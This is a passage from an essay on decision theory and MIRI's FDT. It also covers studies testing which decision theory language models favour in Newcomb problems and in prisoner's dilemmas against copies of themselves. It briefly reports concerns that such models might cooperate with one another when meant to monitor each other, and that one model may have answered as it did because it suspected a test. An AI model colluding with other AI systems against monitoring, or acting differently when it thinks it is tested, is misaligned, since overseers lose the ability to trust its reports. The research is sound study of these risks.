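Other academic decision theorists were nearly as quiet. MacAskill said he wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in 2019 partly because of the lack of public discussion. In 2026 a philosophy blogger who thought FDT was clearly wrong tried to count the academic decision theorists who accepted it. He first counted one, Levinstein, then changed the count to zero because Levinstein does not accept the theory he had helped to present. A reader replied that the count missed philosophers at AI companies and independent research groups, and that many of them accept some form of FDT. Neither the blogger nor the reader cited a survey.

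The workshop series did not resume under its own name, as far as its website shows. In June 2026 the DECISION-AI site listed nothing after the three workshops and the cancelled meeting in Beijing. Its publications section had a "Special Issue I" but no second issue.

### What MIRI's researchers thought of EDT

Soares and Fallenstein had rejected EDT in 2015. In 2021, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI discussed it with his colleague Demski and two philosophers at Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant said that EDT is "obviously philosophically correct" in the way that Bayesian reasoning is. He called CDT an uglier theory that gives the same answers under ideal conditions, but he thought its structure was better suited to real agents, whose beliefs are flawed.

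Garrabrant sorted decision theories much as MacDermott and colleagues later would. He asked whether the agent identifies with one physical body or with an algorithm, whether it compares its options by conditional probabilities or by counterfactuals, and whether it is updateless. He thought that FDT was mostly an answer to the first question. Demski said that nearly everyone who had thought hard about it agreed on that answer, but that the other two were still open. Demski had doubts about UDT in particular, because he was not sure that a realistic agent has a definite set of beliefs from before its observations. At times he had thought the approach was doomed, though he still wanted agents to pay in counterfactual mugging.

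Bensinger said philosophers might have thought MIRI was more committed than this because of how the 2017 paper presented FDT. The paper used counterfactuals, which MIRI expected philosophers to find easier to follow, and did not make clear that FDT could also use conditional probabilities. According to Soares, Wei Dai declined to be a co-author partly because he preferred to use conditional probabilities. The critics who objected to FDT's impossible suppositions were therefore attacking a part of the theory that its own supporters disagreed about.

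Demski also came close to one of Price's views, without mentioning him. He argued that a CDT agent that learns causal relations by experiment, and plays Newcomb's game many times against a perfect predictor, will come to believe that its choice determines what is in the box, because no experiment could show otherwise. It will therefore take one box. Price had reached the same result by redefining causal dependence. Demski warned that his argument needed contentious assumptions about how a CDT agent learns.

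Beckstead asked how these ideas apply to voting: if your decision is linked to the decisions of people who think like you, how many extra votes does your candidate get when you vote? Demski said he would look at how strongly the decisions are correlated. But if you vote because of an argument from decision theory, few other voters are reasoning as you are, so you should mostly act as if you had one vote.

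Nobody in the exchange credits Ahmed, Price or any other Cambridge philosopher with an idea or a change of view. Garrabrant's sympathy for EDT also doesn't show that MIRI had changed its position, because he did not help write the 2015 papers that rejected EDT.

### Soares on controlling the past

In August 2021 Carlsmith published an essay called "Can you control the past?" Soares sent him comments saying that he did not think he personally could. He thought that a simple decision procedure controls the past, one that he follows and that a predictor may have worked through before him. A predictor might know that Soares will take one box without knowing what he would draw if handed a pen, because the drawing depends on many details of his personality and recent thoughts, while the choice of boxes depends only on a small part of him that other people could share.

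Price and Soares both take one box. Price was willing to say that the contents of the box depend causally on the player's choice, while Soares would say that the player and the predictor have followed the same procedure and that the player has no influence over the predictor.

Soares also answered MacAskill's complaint that FDT tells people to turn down guaranteed payoffs. He used a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which you are stranded in the desert and a selfish driver will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him $10,000 when you get there. Suppose he is never wrong. A CDT agent would keep the money once in the city, since paying could no longer help, so the driver leaves the agent to die. An FDT agent would pay, so the driver takes the agent to safety.

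MacAskill would say that the FDT agent at the cash machine gives up a certain $10,000. Soares replied that keeping the money in the city was never possible. If the agent were not going to pay, he would not be in the city, just as he could not defect while an exact copy of him cooperated. Carlsmith pointed out that, because the agent can see that he is in the city, a critic could then accuse FDT of being wrong about the facts, which is worse than giving bad advice. Soares agreed that this was a valid objection to his actual position, and that the complaint about guaranteed payoffs was not.

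Soares did not think it mattered that real predictors make mistakes. He argued that one can split any such problem into the case where the predictor is right and the case where it is wrong, and that all the theories agree on how to combine the two. Any disagreement must then be about one of the cases, and he thought it would be the one where the predictor is right. He said he had written down what looked like a proof.

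A follower of CDT has a good reason to reject the split between cases where the prediction is right and cases where it is wrong. If the opaque box is full, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong, so the agent's act determines which case it is in. CDT does not allow an agent to treat as fixed something that its act influences, which is the mistake the student made in deciding not to study.

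### Asking language models about Newcomb's problem

Kumar had asked which decision procedure to install, but the developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, do not write a decision theory into them. The models learn from huge amounts of text and from further training, so researchers began to test which decision theory, if any, the models had learned.

Oesterheld was one of the first. In 2024 he and several co-authors published a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. It has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what CDT would recommend, and 130 about the attitudes of the AI model being tested, such as whether it would take one box. Random guessing would get 40% of the first kind right, according to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*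 (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98%.

The 2024 study found that models that did better on the questions with correct answers were also more likely to give answers favouring EDT over CDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners) reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. Models also scored higher and favoured EDT more when they used more computation to answer. DTBench's developers later reported that the correlation between ability and favouring EDT was 0.97 for Anthropic's models (the maximum is 1), about 0.55 for OpenAI's models and 0.8 for all models together.

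"Siding with EDT" is a misleading label, because FDT gives the same answer as EDT to most of the 130 questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend:

| What Mythos 5 concluded | Transcripts | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agrees with EDT, against CDT | 90 | FDT's answer in all 90 |
| FDT agrees with CDT, against EDT | 12 | FDT's answer in 10 |

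Mythos 5 therefore followed FDT, as it understood the theory, in 100 of the 102 cases. But twelve cases is a small number, and nobody had independently checked what FDT recommends in them. The sample also leaves out every transcript in which the model did not consider FDT.

Anthropic published part of one transcript, on Soares and Fallenstein's example of the letter to a share-trading system. Mythos 5 refused to pay, as CDT and FDT recommend. But it recognised the problem, attributed it to the later paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, recalled that they favoured refusing, and concluded that this was the expected answer. It is hard to tell from such an answer whether a model finds an argument convincing or remembers what somebody published. Anthropic acknowledged that the model might have answered this way partly because it suspected a test.

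Other informal tests had similar limits. One tester reported early in 2026 that every major model took one box in Newcomb's problem and smoked in the smoking problem. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that combination, but so do Price and Ahmed, using the lottery test and the tickle defence. Another tester found that Claude Fable 5 normally took both boxes but took only one if the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think, which suggests that its usual answer depended partly on their opinion.

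Nobody has established why more capable models move away from CDT. DTBench's developers tested one simple explanation, that weaker models lean the same way but misunderstand the questions. General ability still predicted a model's attitude after they controlled for how well it understood the particular situation. Others have suggested that the cause is training text from LessWrong, the online forum where much of the discussion of UDT and FDT took place. If so, MIRI's writing may have influenced models more directly than philosophers, but there is no direct evidence for this.

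### Games between similar models

A model that endorses cooperation in a quiz might still defect in a game. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each level.

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. With the scores, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. The others behaved differently:

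| Model | Behaviour as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at 80%, in 7 answers out of 10, then returns to defecting |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both acts throughout, and cooperates slightly more at high scores |

The models' written reasoning resembles the philosophers' arguments. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, and so defected even when the score was 100%, as a CDT agent would. Other models took the score as the probability that the other player would act as they did and used it to calculate expected value, as EDT recommends. They mostly gave their own gain as the reason for cooperating and rarely mentioned the other player's.

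Kundu and colleagues proposed a new kind of equilibrium to describe this behaviour. Suppose both players use the same strategy s, and one considers switching to another strategy, s′. Let b be the probability, in that player's eyes, that the other will make the same switch. The players are in equilibrium if no switch is an improvement:

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b × s′ + (1 − b) × s)

Here u is the payoff to the player considering the switch. The second term in each bracket is the other player's strategy, which after the switch is a mixture of s′ and s. If b is 0, the other player never follows, and this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the two always switch together, so they can settle only on the strategy that is best when both use it.

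Take FairBot's game again (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects):

Switching from mutual defection to cooperation: b × 2 + (1 − b) × 0 = 2b

Switching from mutual cooperation to defection: b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

The first switch yields more than 1 if b is more than a half, and the second yields more than 2 if b is less than a half. So mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is more than a half, whereas Spohn's dependency equilibria also include mutual defection. The new concept gives a single answer because it takes b as given, but it does not explain where b comes from or why a rational player should believe in it. Kundu and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the concept describes what language models do.

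The experiments suggest that the models are not very careful when judging how similar they are to an opponent. Some cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was not available. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even responded to scores that were random noise. Models that read each other's reasoning to judge similarity consistently rated each other as very similar. An opponent could exploit such a model by claiming to resemble it and then defecting.

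Kundu and colleagues cite Ahmed's 2021 book for EDT and, in a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares for the idea that the players' acts may be logically linked, not just correlated. They add that people had often treated EDT-style reasoning as a philosophical curiosity with little relevance to humans, but that it seems much more appropriate for AI agents that may literally share a decision-making module.

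### Training a model towards CDT

Like MacDermott and colleagues, Anthropic saw a risk that models leaning towards EDT would cooperate when they are supposed to monitor one another. It added that other agents might find such models easier to cooperate with. It also mentioned an argument that reinforcement learning pushes models towards CDT, because it rewards acts that cause a high score.

In a small 2026 experiment, researchers tested a version of this argument on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They trained it on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. Kimi answered each problem 16 times, and the researchers scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more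 likely.

Suppose that 8 of the 16 answers are to cooperate. Each of them meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, while each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors:

Cooperate: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ −0.07

Defect: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07

Training therefore favours defection until the model defects in all 16 answers and each scores 0, although each would have scored 1 if the model had cooperated in all of them. The scoring compares each answer with the others while holding the others fixed, which is how a CDT agent compares its acts. Oesterheld had shown that the scoring rule can override an agent's own decision theory, and here it seems to have changed the theory the model professed.

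After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and 2 switched the other way. For comparison, the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same open question, and each model chose FDT in all 100 of its answers.

The researchers had designed the training to produce the effect cheaply, and thought it very unlikely that a company would train a model on exactly these games. Ordinary training with several agents might have a similar but much weaker effect, which a developer might easily undo. Kimi's new opinion depended on the wording of the question. Before training, it never said that cooperating with a copy was irrational, but afterwards it said so 18 times out of 20. When the researchers asked instead whether LessWrong, whose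 users mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, Kimi said no all 20 times, both before and after training.
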